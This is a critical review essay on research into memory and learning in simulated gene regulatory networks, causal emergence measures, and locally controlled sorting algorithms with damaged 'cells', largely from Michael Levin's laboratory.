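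Some of the percentages are based on very few cases. One of the 2022 examples, a model of a protein called MAPK, has only three nodes, so there are six ways to assign the roles. Two of them passed the pretest, and one of those two showed stimulus-only memory, which gives the network a memory capacity of 50%.

Biswas and colleagues then checked how far the results depended on the conditions:

- **Stimulus strength.** With stimuli 10 or 50 times the baseline instead of 100 times, 52% of the models kept the same number of memories and 10% lost some. Four models had half as many again, perhaps because the full-strength stimulus had been too strong.
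- **Noise.** When random fluctuations ran throughout the simulation, 83% of the models kept their memories. The average amount of memory rose by 20%, and associative memory gained the most.
- **Time.** After waits up to 100 times as long as the first, 18 of the 30 models with stimulus-only memory still had at least half of it. Most losses came early, and eight models lost everything.

Even the weakest of these stimuli was ten times the baseline, so we can learn little from the survey about ordinary fluctuations in a cell's chemistry. The result for noise is more surprising. Noise might push a network into a state that training alone could not reach. It might also double the response by accident, which would count as a success in the test. Running the noisy networks without training would show how often that happens. The four models that gained most from noise all had a strong natural rhythm,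 but other rhythmic models gained nothing, and the researchers left the cause open.

The networks differed most from dogs when researchers tried to teach them two associations. When the second training followed the first, every network lost both associations, whether it was a biological model or a random network. When the researchers trained both at once, two of the biological networks kept both in some cases. The random networks did better, with about half keeping both.

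The 2022 survey also looked for habituation. The researchers stimulated a node six times, for longer each time, with rests in between. They counted habituation if the response fell to two-thirds or less of its previous level every time, and they found at least one instance in each of 27 models. In the case they illustrate, the stimulated node never returned to its normal level during the rests, so each new stimulation was weaker than the last. This looks like the network equivalent of a sense organ becoming less sensitive, which the standard definition of habituation excludes.

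In 17 of those models, stimulating a third node could stop the decline. This resembles dishabituation, the test that helped rule out fatigue in fruit flies. But the extra stimulus may only have reset the first node, and the survey does not distinguish between the two explanations. Sensitization also appeared in 27 models and was much harder to undo.

### Circuits designed to learn

Levin's group looked for learning in networks that nobody had built to learn. Other researchers had already designed networks that were meant to learn, and these make it easier to see what conditioning requires.

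Fernando, Liekens and colleagues (2008), in *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, based theirs on Hebbian learning, the principle that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. Their circuit has two chemical inputs and one output protein, p. Each input has a helper protein, w₁ or w₂, which does the job of a connection's strength. The equations are:

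dp/dt = v₁ × [D₁ w₁⁴/(K⁴ + w₁⁴) + D₂ w₂⁴/(K⁴ + w₂⁴)] − (loss of p)

dw₂/dt = v₂ × D₂ × p²/(L² + p²) − (loss of w₂)

D₁ and D₂ are close to 1 when the corresponding input is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The other letters are constants. In the first equation, an input produces p only if its helper is already there. In the second, the cell makes w₂ only when the second input and p are present together. The equation for w₁ is the same as for w₂, except that the cell also makes a little w₁ all the time.

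Before training there is plenty of w₁ but no w₂, so the first input produces p and the second has no effect. When the inputs arrive together, the first produces p, and p and the second input then produce w₂. Because w₂ breaks down slowly, the second input can afterwards produce p on its own. In the simulation, after one 20-minute pairing, the second input still worked alone more than eight hours later. By then the concentration of w₂ had fallen to 56 nanomolar, still above the threshold of about 16. Fernando and colleagues put the limit at about ten and a half hours. A bacterium would have divided by then, and its daughters might inherit the association.

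They also say that the circuit shows extinction. In Pavlov's dogs, the response fades when the metronome keeps sounding without food. The equations seem to imply the reverse. Whenever the second input (the metronome) produces p, that input and p together make more w₂, so giving the second input alone would renew the memory, which would fade only if it went unused.

Sorek and colleagues designed a circuit that can unlearn. Its memory is a bistable gene whose level is either low or high. Food and signal together make a jump to the high level more likely, and food without the signal makes a jump back more likely. Noise in the cell causes the jumps, and their rate depends exponentially on the height of the barrier between the two states:

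rate ∝ e^(−barrier/noise)

If the barrier falls from ten times the noise to five times, jumps become about 150 times more frequent. A modest change in the inputs can therefore control when the memory changes. Like animals, the circuit usually needs several pairings. In one simulation, the gene jumped to the high level at the third pairing and jumped back after food had come four times without the signal.

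Sorek and colleagues also set a higher standard for associative learning. It should be specific, so that the animal responds to the trained signal and not to everything, and general, so that many different signals could have served. A rabbit, for example, can learn to blink at a tone or a light if a puff of air to the eye follows. Earlier gene circuits could learn only the few signals their designers had provided for. Sorek and colleagues achieved generality by giving a cell many bistable genes and letting each signal act on a different combination of them. The number of associations a cell can store grows with the square root of the number of these genes, so storing twice as many associations takes four times as many genes.

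In 2014, Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in *Programming a Pavlovian-like conditioning circuit in Escherichia coli*, went further and put a conditioning circuit into living bacteria. Its logic, as Xi and Ouyang (2016), in *Using Sub-Network Combinations to Scale Up an Enumeration Method*, describe it, uses two AND gates, one OR gate and one bit of memory. In words, that comes to two rules:

- The memory turns on when food and bell arrive together, and then stays on.
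- The response turns on when there is food, or when there is a bell and the memory is on.

Levin and Biswas use the same scheme to explain associative memory in a Boolean network. The bacteria show that genes in a living cell can carry out conditioning when engineers install the right circuit, but they are not evidence that natural circuits do so.

Xi and Ouyang's results suggest that such circuits are rare. They examined all 19,683 three-node networks, each with 10,000 sets of reaction rates. They first looked for networks that could do the learning half of the task, which requires a memory that turns on only for food and bell together and then stays on. Only 101 networks did this with more than 0.7% of the sets. They also found that the full task of learning and recall was too complex for any three-node network. Yet the three-gene network in the table above passes the 2021 test, because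 that test does not require the bell to turn the response on. How common conditioning seems in gene networks therefore depends heavily on how strictly one defines it.

The bacterium *E. coli* shows a different kind of anticipation that is easy to confuse with learning. It reacts to a rise in temperature by preparing for low oxygen, since the two tend to come in that order when a mammal swallows it. Vidal-Saez and Garcia-Ojalvo (2025), in *Structural determinants of soft memory in recurrent biological networks*, call this "temporal associative learning". Fernando and colleagues disagree, because evolution linked the two events over many generations and no single bacterium had to learn the link. Their view seems right if conditioning is the comparison, since a dog doesn't learn to salivate at the taste of food either.

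### Is the memory just a switch?

The simplest explanation for the surveys' results is that training moves the network from one stable state to another. One can prove this for the Boolean networks. After the experimenter releases the stimuli, the network follows the same rules as before training. If it also returned to the same state, it would react to the neutral stimulus as it did in the pretest. So lasting memory requires a different state, and once the network has settled, that state can only be on another attractor or at another point on the same cycle.

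Biswas and colleagues accept much of this. They write that self-sustaining feedback "may be one explanation for simple memories", and at least two of the models they surveyed had first appeared in papers about bistable switches. A one-bit switch would also explain why a second training wipes out the first. But they think feedback is only one of several ways to support memory, and other research on models agrees:

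- Sevlever, Waisman and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent memory in network topologies following temporary stimuli*, found that positive feedback sustains long-term memory, particularly when it makes a circuit bistable. But circuits that oscillate can do without it, because a brief input can shift the timing of the rhythm.
- *Long lived transients in gene regulation* describes a gene without any feedback whose activity depends on the order of past events, simply because it takes so long to settle.
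- Vidal-Saez and Garcia-Ojalvo simulated the 70 genes at the core of *E. coli*'s network, which influence one another in loops. Traces of recent inputs echoed in the activity of these genes for a while, as ripples do in a pond. The researchers had to choose the strengths of the connections at random, since the database records only which genes affect which and whether the effect is positive or negative.

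Biswas and colleagues mainly reply that a switch meets their definition of memory, which depends only on behaviour. They compare the MAPK model to a latch, the electronic circuit that stores a single bit. On that definition, finding the switch explains how the memory works but doesn't refute it. This is a good answer for memory, because computer memory also consists of switches and still counts as memory. It is less convincing for learning, because neither a latch nor a set of three genes the experimenter picked in advance meets Sorek and colleagues' standard of generality.

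The phrase "without rewiring" also sounds more remarkable than it is. In a model of a brain, connection strengths are numbers that change during learning, so one could equally say that the brain changes state while its rules stay the same. Fernando and colleagues call w₂ a "weight", the usual word for connection strength in a neural network, and whether it belongs to the wiring or the state is largely the modeller's choice. The distinction matters more in medicine, because giving a patient a drug for a week is much easier than editing their genes.

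### Searching every combination

Pavlov chose the food, the metronome and the saliva before he began, whereas Biswas and colleagues had a computer try every possible choice of three genes for these roles and report the ones that worked. Suppose that one choice in a thousand has associative memory for no interesting reason, and that the choices are independent. A network of ten genes offers 720 choices, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁷²⁰, or about 51%, and with 25 genes success is practically certain.

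The simulations are deterministic unless someone adds noise, so each of these successes would be a real fact about the model, unlike a false positive in an experiment on living cells. An engineer looking for a drug target needs only one success, so it makes sense to search every choice. But "this network can learn" then means that at least one choice out of hundreds or thousands passed, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a dog can learn.

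In 2021 the researchers compared the 35 biological networks with random ones, using the same search for both. They made 100 scrambled versions of each network, keeping the number of genes and the number of inputs to each gene but changing which genes provided the inputs and how these combined. The biological networks had more memory than the scrambled ones, mainly stimulus-only and transfer memory, the two simplest types. The researchers suggested that evolution had favoured memory, either directly or as a by-product of something else useful.

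The 2022 comparison used 500 random networks according to the main text, but 2,000 according to a chart caption. Every type of memory except associative memory, the type most like Pavlov's conditioning, was more common in the biological models than in the random networks. Memory in the biological models also survived better when the researchers deleted and added connections. The difference from random networks was very large for sensitization but not statistically significant for habituation (p = 0.15), although the paper concludes that habituation is not due to network properties alone.

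So the comparison resolves the worry about searching in the case of the simpler types of memory, but not in the case of associative memory. Also, the random networks in 2022 all had ten nodes and used a single standard equation for gene activity, while the biological models varied in size and used equations for particular chemical reactions. A difference in memory could therefore come from the equations rather than from the networks' origin.

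The databases themselves may be another source of bias. Biologists tend to model networks that do something interesting, such as keep time or commit a cell to dividing, so published models may contain more switches and rhythms than a fair sample of the networks in living cells. If so, the extra memory would partly reflect what biologists choose to study rather than what evolution favours. One could test this by comparing the published models with networks that someone mapped without knowing their function.

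### The state of laboratory confirmation

The main limitation Biswas and colleagues list is that they studied each network as a model in isolation, while in a cell it would be connected to everything else. The first claim of the patent application goes further, covering a method of treatment in which a doctor repeatedly gives a patient an effective drug together with an inert one, until the inert one works alone. If this worked, patients could avoid much of the harm from toxic drugs. Levin and Biswas said they would test the idea in the laboratory on neuroblastoma and immune cells.

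The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Re-training molecular networks* describes a grant to Levin for such work from April 2022 to March 2026. It says what the discovery could do for medicine "if verified in the lab" but reports no results. Two later studies also used models: Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, and *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*. Lissek (2025), writing about how single cells might learn, calls changes in gene activity a "promising candidate" for the mechanism, but cites modelling studies for the claim that gene networks can form associations. By late 2026, no laboratory seems to have reported associative memory in a natural gene network.

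There is better evidence for the simpler types. Sorek and colleagues point out that bistability occurs in natural networks as well as engineered ones. One example is the set of genes that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose. These genes help the cell take in more of the chemical that switches them on, so at intermediate levels of that chemical they can be either on or off.

Cells also remember past conditions in ways that the surveyed models leave out. Ge and Brickner (2024) review genes that respond faster the second time a cell meets a stimulus, even after the cell has divided several times. This memory depends on changes at the gene's own control regions, not only on which other genes are active. In *Promoter DNA methylation and transcription factor condensation are linked to transcriptional memory*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2024) unexpectedly found memory in an artificial gene inserted into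 mammalian cells and linked it partly to methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. Their result challenges biologists' usual assumption that a gene responds to a given input the same way every time.

These findings make it more plausible that gene activity can carry a memory, but they also make the network theory harder to test. The neuroblastoma model gives a specific prediction to test. Experimenters could raise WEE1 and TPX2 together in some cells and at separate times in others, let both return to normal, and then raise TPX2 alone. If PP2A rose only in the first group, they would have associative learning in a living cell. They would still need to check that the treatment had not killed the cells that responded differently, and to look for new chemical marks on the DNA, because a cell that stores its memory there has changed more than the state of its network.

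## Gene regulatory networks: automated searches and the effects of training

The 2021 and 2022 surveys tried every choice of three nodes, but with only a few kinds of stimulus. A network might also have abilities that only an unusual input brings out, and nobody can test every possible input. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with curiosity-driven search, a method engineers first used to help robots learn which movements produce which results.

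Etcheverry and colleagues took 30 models from BioModels, the database used in the 2022 survey. In each experiment, the program set the starting level of every node, ran the equations for 2,500 simulated seconds and recorded the final levels of two chosen nodes. Starting levels could range from a twentieth of a node's usual minimum to 20 times its usual maximum. They counted each pair of nodes as a separate system, for a total of 432.

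After some random experiments to begin with, the program repeats four steps:

1. Pick a target, meaning a pair of end levels, at random from an area slightly larger than the one it has reached so far.
2. Find the past experiment that ended closest to the target.
3. Change that experiment's starting levels a little, at random, and run the model again.
4. Record where the two nodes ended up, whether or not they hit the target.

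Suppose that 99% of starting levels lead to the same small patch of end states. A random search of 450 experiments would reach an end state outside the patch only four or five times. In a curiosity-driven search, once one experiment ends outside the patch, most targets lie outside it too. The past experiment nearest to those targets is the one that ended outside, and small changes to it will probably produce more end states outside the patch.

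To compare the two methods, Etcheverry and colleagues drew a small disc around every end state and measured the total area covered. On average, curiosity-driven search covered significantly more area after 290 experiments than random search did after 900. It had no advantage in systems where random starting levels already led to many different end states. They also used curiosity-driven search to design three-gene circuits that oscillate, this time letting the program change the connections too. In 5,000 trials, it found 1,167 such circuits and random search found 42.

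One of the journal's reviewers objected that beating random search doesn't show that the method finds a model's true end states. Etcheverry and colleagues responded by testing it on two simple models with known answers. One has a single steady state, and the other, a model of diabetes, has a healthy state and a diseased one. The search found all three states. This is a fair check that the program works, but nobody knows how much it misses in the complicated models it is meant for.

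### Reaching many states and returning to one

Most of the systems could reach a wide range of end states, an ability that Etcheverry and colleagues call versatility. They call the end states goals, though they say they do not mean purposes. But these systems ended in different places when they started in different places, as a marble on a flat table does because it stays wherever someone puts it. Versatility is therefore not evidence of goals, even in the minimal sense.

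Ordinary chemistry may explain some of the versatility. When one molecule turns into another and back again at equal rates, the reactions only redistribute what was there at the start. A mixture that starts with 10 units in total therefore settles at 5 of each molecule, and one that starts with 20 settles at 10 of each. One of the 30 models may behave like this. Its original version holds some concentrations fixed and has one steady state. When Etcheverry and colleagues let every concentration vary, a range of steady states appeared. They also let fixed concentrations vary in eight other models.

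They then tested which end states held up better when the system was disturbed. They reran about a tenth of the experiments in each system, disturbing each one in 54 ways. The disturbances were random noise in the levels, sudden pushes, or "walls" that blocked two nodes from levels they would normally have passed through. They measured sensitivity by how far the end state moved, relative to the size of the undisturbed path.

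Sensitivity was typically fairly low, but systems varied a great deal. Some followed long paths with loops and detours and still reached the same end state after several pushes. Others stopped at a wall, like James's iron filings at the card. In a model of the proteins ERK, which promotes cell growth, and RKIP, which restrains it, one pair of nodes usually followed a parallel path to a different end state after a push. That would make sense if the push had added material that the reactions could not remove.

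The systems that got past walls come closer to passing James's test than a marble in a bowl does, since they reached the same end by a different path. But a wall restricted only two nodes. The other nodes kept changing, and their changes could move the restricted pair around the wall, much as water flows around a stone. These results are good evidence of robust end states, some of which qualify as goals in the minimal sense, but they are not evidence that a network tries one means, fails and chooses another.

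Etcheverry and colleagues also suggest that evolution may have favoured versatility, because the biological networks had much more of it than random ones. The average score for each group of organisms was between 0.117 and 0.238, and no random network scored above 0.026. However, the way they chose the networks guaranteed a gap of this kind. A biological system entered the study only if 50 random starts led to more than four distinguishable end states. None of the 300 random networks passed that test, so the comparison used the most versatile of those that had failed. With four end states at most, and a disc of radius 0.05 around each, the highest possible score was

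4 × π × 0.05² / (1 + 2 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.026

Etcheverry and colleagues attribute this limit to the random networks' equations, in which each node's level drifts towards a value set by its inputs. The starting amounts therefore have no lasting effect unless they tip the network into another stable state. In the mixture of two molecules, the total stays constant, so the starting amounts do have a lasting effect. The gap may therefore reflect the difference between two kinds of equation more than the effects of evolution. Human models also scored higher on average than bacterial and plant models, but there was only one plant model, and a reviewer doubted that readers could conclude much from such small groups.

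### Measuring whether a network works as a whole

Levin's group has also asked whether training makes a network more of a unit. They test this with one of several measures of causal emergence, which is the extent to which a whole system predicts or determines its future beyond what its parts do separately.

Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, explain the idea with eyesight. Each eye sees some things the other does not, and both see many of the same things, but a person sees depth only with both eyes open. Information about a network's future can be divided the same way. Some of it comes from only one part, some is available from either part, and some is available only from both parts together.

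For example, suppose that each of two genes turns on at the next step if exactly one of the pair is on now, and otherwise turns off. All four starting combinations are equally likely. An observer who knows the state of only one gene can't predict the next step better than chance, because it still depends on the other gene. An observer who knows both can predict it perfectly, which takes one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question.

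In general, let W be the information that two parts together give about the next step. Let P and Q be the information that each gives alone, and R the information that either one would give. The information available only from the two together is

S = W − P − Q + R

R is added back at the end because subtracting both P and Q removes it twice. In the two-gene example, W is 1 and the rest are 0, so S is 1.

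W, P and Q follow from the data, but R depends on which of several proposed definitions of shared information researchers use. If W is 1.5, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.7, R could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so S could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. One common definition sets R equal to the smaller of P and Q, which gives the highest value of S.

S has two components. Downward causation is what only the whole predicts about the future of single parts, and causal decoupling is what only the whole predicts about the future of the whole. Pigozzi and Levin add them together and treat the sum as a measure of "selfhood", or of how integrated an agent is. They used this definition for gene networks and later for artificial neural networks. In the later study they calculated it like this:

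1. Record the activity of every node over time.
2. For every pair of nodes, work out how much the activity of one says about the activity of the other one step later. If the two have a correlation of ρ and follow a bell curve, the answer is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83.
3. Use these numbers to cut the network in two, roughly where the links are weakest.
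4. Average the activity within each half, which leaves two signals.
5. Calculate the score from those two signals.

The cut makes the calculation manageable for large networks, but the "parts" are then two averages instead of individual nodes. If one node rises while another in the same half falls by the same amount, their average stays flat and the score reflects neither change. A score could also change because the cut has moved.

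Despite its name, the score measures prediction, since every step uses recordings of what the network did. Something can predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts rain. *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators* (2026), which applies the same kind of score to a chemical model of the origin of life, acknowledges that "predictive ability is not conclusive of causality". In that model, early changes in the score helped predict when self-replicating mixtures would appear. The researchers then intervened to change the score and found that they could encourage or prevent self-replication. This is better evidence of causation, but changing the score requires changing the molecules, and the molecular changes alone may explain the result.

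### What training did to the score

Pigozzi and colleagues calculated causal emergence for 29 biological network models before, during and after Pavlovian training, and report that training increased it. The networks responded in five distinct ways, which correlated with biological categories but did not match the usual ways of classifying networks by structure or function. The five groups average only about six networks each, so this correlation needs checking on a larger collection.

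The journal, *Communications Biology*, published an erratum to the study in February 2026. Two of the three researchers, Pigozzi and Levin, seem to think the main conclusion survived, since they repeated that May that the networks' causal emergence had increased after conditioning.

Even if the score rises reliably, learning may not be the reason. A network with fixed rules can keep a memory only by ending up in a different state, and that state may have a different score even if it stores nothing useful. For instance, training might move a network from steady levels into a rhythm, which would give an observer much more to predict. To show that learning matters, researchers would need to give the same stimuli at separate times and find that the score rises less. They could also compare sets of three nodes that learned the association with sets in the same network that had the same training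 but did not learn it.

Pigozzi and colleagues go further and write that learning can "reify the existence of an agent", or make it more real. They suggest that evolution favours this. They disclose that Levin's laboratory receives funding from Astonishing Labs, a company hoping to use the basal cognition of molecular networks in medicine.

### Erasing a memory

If cells can learn at this level, they may learn things that harm the patient. A drug may stop working after repeated doses, or a disease may continue after its original cause has gone. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* proposes treating such problems by erasing the network's memories. The Levin Lab's *Preprints* page lists it as a 2025 bioRxiv preprint by Pigozzi, Cirrito and Levin. They report that further stimuli can erase memories in simulated networks without changing the networks' connections,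 and they describe an automated method for finding stimuli that delete particular memories.

Training on a second association had already erased memories in the 2022 survey, so it is not surprising that stimuli can do this. Deleting one memory while leaving others intact would be harder and more useful, since a doctor would not want to reset every effect of a cell's history.

Etcheverry and colleagues had already shown that a program can search for a corrective stimulus. In the ERK and RKIP model, six of the ten most robust end states had high ERK and low RKIP, a combination that researchers often associate with tumours. The program tried random sequences of ten levels of a third protein, each held for ten seconds, and kept the sequence that moved the network closest to a region the researchers had labelled healthy. The best sequence moved all six states there, even with noise, pushes and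 walls. The method needs only a way to apply the stimulus and a way to score the result, so it could also be used to find a stimulus that makes a network forget its training, by scoring how completely the trained response disappears.

In the preprint, Pigozzi, Cirrito and Levin claim that erasing a network's memory does not erase the gain in causal emergence from learning. They also found that networks with higher causal emergence learned better. They suggest that learning makes a network more integrated and that forgetting does not reverse this change.

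However, a noise-free network that had returned to its state before training would also have returned to its old score. If the score stays high, the network must be in a different state, so the erasing stimulus has removed the trained response without undoing everything that training did. This matters for medicine because a patient's cells might stop showing an unwanted response and still differ from untreated cells in ways that nobody has tested.

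It also makes the score harder to interpret. If the score stays up after the memory has gone, it is not measuring the memory. It may measure some lasting benefit of having learned, as the ratchet idea implies, or a side effect of the stimulation. Training and erasing the same network many times could test this. A ratchet should keep raising the score, at least for a while, and make each new round of learning easier, whereas a side effect might raise the score once and then leave it there.

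### Does a higher score mean more of an agent?

The pair of genes in the earlier example makes it hard to equate the score with agency. Neither gene alone gives any information about the pair's next step, so all of it comes from the two together. Yet both genes turn off within two steps and stay off, and nobody would call the pair an agent. A high score shows that the parts have to be considered together, which is also true of the numbers in a combination lock.

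The best reason to take the score more seriously comes from neuroscience. Pigozzi and Levin cite work in which the score was lower in patients with brain injuries and reflected their reduced awareness, though they do not use it as a sign of consciousness. With human brains, researchers already know there is an agent and want to know how well it is working, so this evidence doesn't show that a rise in the score creates an agent in a model of ten proteins.

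Researchers also disagree about what causal emergence is. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists three approaches. One divides up information, as Levin's group does. Another asks whether a large-scale description of a system can predict its own future without help from the small-scale details. The oldest, which Erik Hoel introduced, compares a detailed description of the system with a simplified one that merges some of its states. In Hoel's approach, an experimenter imagines putting the system into each state equally often and calculates how much the state says about the next one. This is its effective information, and causal emergence is

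effective information of the simplified description − effective information of the detailed description

Merging states can increase effective information when it hides noise. Suppose a system has four states, A to D. It jumps at random among A, B and C, but D always leads to D. The detailed description has 0.81 bits of effective information. If the experimenter merges A, B and C into one state, each of the two resulting states always leads to itself. Effective information rises to 1 bit, so causal emergence is about 0.19 bits.

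For the pair of genes, causal emergence is negative by Hoel's measure, at about −0.08, but 1 by the measure Levin's group used. The detailed description has 1 bit of effective information. The best simplification, which treats the two combinations with exactly one gene on as a single state, has only 0.92 bits.

Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, also say that emergence is negative in many systems that are deterministic at the detailed level, as most of the gene network simulations are. They also provide the best defence of causal emergence against the charge that it depends on an arbitrary formula. They examined over a dozen measures of causation from different fields and found that all of them could be higher in a simplified description than in a detailed one. But this finding supports Hoel's comparison between descriptions, not a score that compares a whole with its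 two halves. Hoel's approach also involves a choice because, as *Emergence* (2025) points out, someone has to decide beforehand how to merge the states.

A higher score does not always go with learning or better performance either. Pigozzi and Levin tested neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to surviving in a simple version of Minecraft. The causal emergence of a network's internal activity early in training predicted its final reward better than several standard measures did. In most tasks, causal emergence also moved in the same direction as the reward over training as a whole, though not from one moment to the next. These results support the idea that the score captures something useful about learning.

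*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) reports a different pattern in artificial agents built on active inference, a theory in which agents act to keep what they sense in line with what they predict. Their total score fell after training. Downward causation, which made up most of the score in untrained agents, fell to about a third of its earlier value. Causal decoupling rose from an average of −0.51 to +0.12 and was positive in 22 of 30 runs, up from 9. If the total measured a system's degree of agency, training would have reduced it. Decoupling could instead be treated as the component that matters, but it would have to be chosen before seeing the results.

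Levin's own TAME framework suggests a better test, because its criterion for a description is how much prediction and control it gives. Etcheverry and colleagues have recorded how well hundreds of systems return to their end states after noise, pushes and walls. Researchers could calculate causal emergence for the same models and check whether higher scores predict better recovery, and whether they predict it more accurately than simpler properties such as the number of nodes or the presence of positive feedback. If training then raised both the score and the network's ability to recover, that would be some reason to connect the score with agency.

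## Sorting algorithms: local control, damaged cells and backtracking

A model of a gene network can contain dozens of equations, and the cell it represents contains far more that nobody has described, so a sceptic can attribute unexpected behaviour in either to an undiscovered mechanism. Zhang and colleagues chose sorting algorithms to rule out this explanation. A sorting algorithm takes only a few lines of code, and anyone can inspect every comparison and move, so any surprising ability would have to come from the rules themselves.

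Zhang and colleagues' study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and, according to The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*, in the journal *Adaptive Behavior* in 2024. Sorting also resembles the way embryos arrange their organs in the right order from head to tail. Each number, which the study calls a "cell", represents a piece of tissue, and its value represents that tissue's proper place. A jumbled list is therefore a very simplified version of a tadpole with a scrambled face.

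### Three ways to sort a list

Bubble sort goes along a list comparing neighbours and swaps any two that are in the wrong order. It repeats this from the beginning until a pass makes no swaps. Plus' *Happy birthday quicksort* uses the list 6, 4, 1, 7 as an example. The first pass swaps 6 with 4 and then 6 with 1, which gives 4, 1, 6, 7. The second pass swaps 4 with 1, and the third makes no swaps because the list is in order.

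Insertion sort builds a sorted stretch at the left end. It starts with 6 alone, takes the 4 and moves it past the 6, then takes the 1 and moves it past both. The 7 is already in place. Selection sort finds the smallest number in the list and swaps it with the number in first place, then does the same for second place with the remaining numbers, and so on. Here it needs only one swap, of 1 with 6.

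Nobody uses bubble sort for its speed. Astrachan's *Bubble Sort* traces the algorithm's long survival in textbooks and quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's verdict that it has "nothing to recommend it, except a catchy name". Zhang and colleagues wanted a familiar algorithm, so its place in textbooks suited them.

### Giving each number its own rule

Normally a central program sees the whole list and moves the numbers around. Zhang and colleagues removed it and had each number follow a rule of its own, which they call cell-view sorting. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*, Levin describes this as each cell having preferences about its neighbours, so that a four wants a five on its right and a three on its left. The rules themselves are plainer:

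| Algorithm | What a cell can see | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Its two neighbours | Swaps with the left one if that is larger, or with the right one if that is smaller |
| Insertion | Every cell to its left | Swaps with its left neighbour if that is larger and the cells to the left are already in order |
| Selection | The cell in its target place | Swaps with that cell if it is larger; if it is smaller, moves its own target one place to the right |

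In selection sort, every cell starts with first place as its target, so the smallest cells displace the others, which then have to try positions further along.

Zhang and colleagues also damaged some of the cells. These "frozen" cells don't move when their rule requires it. A "movable" frozen cell never starts a swap, though other cells can still swap with it, while an "immovable" one takes no part in swaps. The team added no code to check whether a move had worked.

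In a March 2026 forum post, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, the anonymous user vladiim objects that once every number follows its own rule, the researchers are no longer studying the original algorithm. Any surprising result would then be about systems of many interacting agents, which researchers have explored for decades. This objection is partly right. Cell-view selection sort behaves very differently from the textbook version, but cell-view bubble sort makes the same kind of swap as the original and differs only in the order of the swaps.

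Local sorting isn't new either. Victor (2015), in *Ivan Sutherland and Carver Mead choose bubble sort*, points to a 1977 Scientific American article in which the two engineers preferred bubble sort to the much faster quicksort for machines in which many parts work at once and sending data over a distance uses a lot of resources. Bubble sort suits such a machine because it compares only neighbours, and in a list of 100 numbers as many as 50 separate pairs could swap at once. Orhai, in *Embedding Parallel Computation in a Stochastic Mesh Network*, designed a local version of insertion sort that is also a simplified model of how cells sort themselves in a developing body. Zhang and colleagues' contribution was to treat such a system like an animal in an experiment, putting obstacles in its way and measuring what it did.

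### Why the number of swaps is predictable

All three cell-view algorithms completely sorted lists of 100 different numbers. Over 100 random lists, cell-view bubble sort took an average of 2,448.8 swaps and cell-view insertion sort took 2,482.8. Neither average differed significantly from that of the algorithm's central version.

Any algorithm that sorts a given list only by swapping out-of-order neighbours makes the same number of swaps, whether control is central or local and whatever order the swaps happen in. That number equals the number of inversions in the starting list. An inversion is a pair of numbers in the wrong order relative to each other, whether or not they are neighbours. The list 6, 4, 1, 7 has three: 6 and 4, 6 and 1, and 4 and 1. Swapping two out-of-order neighbours corrects that pair and changes no other, because every other number stays on the same side of both. Each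 swap therefore removes exactly one inversion.

A list of 100 numbers contains 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. In a random list each pair has an even chance of being in the wrong order, so the average number of inversions is

100 × 99/4 = 2,475

The average for 100 random lists should usually fall within one standard error, about 17, of this value. The insertion sort figure is 8 above it and the bubble sort figure is 26 below it (about one and a half standard errors), so both are ordinary results.

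Selection sort is different because its swaps can cover long distances. The central version needs at most 99 swaps for 100 numbers, since each swap puts a number in its final place. The cell-view version took 1,095.5 swaps on average, about 11 times as many as the central version. Its cells repeatedly move into places that cells with smaller numbers later take.

Zhang and colleagues then counted comparisons as well as swaps, because sensing also uses a living cell's energy. By this count, cell-view bubble and insertion sort took fewer steps than the central versions, by factors of 1.5 and 2.03, while cell-view selection sort took 1.17 times as many. They suggest that the first two take fewer steps because cells stop comparing once they are in place.

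The figure for insertion sort is hard to believe. Even a central version that compared every pair of numbers once would take about 7,425 steps (4,950 comparisons and 2,475 swaps). Dividing that by 2.03 gives about 3,660 steps for the cell-view version. Since 2,483 of those were swaps, fewer than 1,200 would be comparisons. But a cell has to compare itself with its neighbour before every swap, so there should be at least 2,483 comparisons. Unless the central version was unusually wasteful, the count must leave out many of the comparisons the cells made.

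In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston said that the first thing to look for was the energy function that the sorting process minimises, meaning some quantity that falls as the sort proceeds. The number of inversions is such a quantity for bubble and insertion sort, because it falls by one at every swap and reaches zero only when the list is in order.

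An undamaged list therefore has a goal in the minimal sense, because it reaches the same final order from any starting order, even if somebody shuffles it halfway through. It has a slightly stronger claim to a goal than a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, since each cell's comparison with its neighbour works as an error signal. But like the marble, the list moves steadily towards its end state, so the interesting cases are those in which something blocks it.

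### What frozen cells do to a list

Zhang and colleagues measured the damage by counting errors, meaning cells that are smaller than their left neighbour. They report these averages for lists with one, two and three frozen cells:

| Cell-view algorithm | Frozen cells | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Bubble | Immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | Movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
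| Selection | Immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

Insertion sort came between the other two for both kinds of damage. All three cell-view versions made fewer errors than the central versions, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that local control is more robust.

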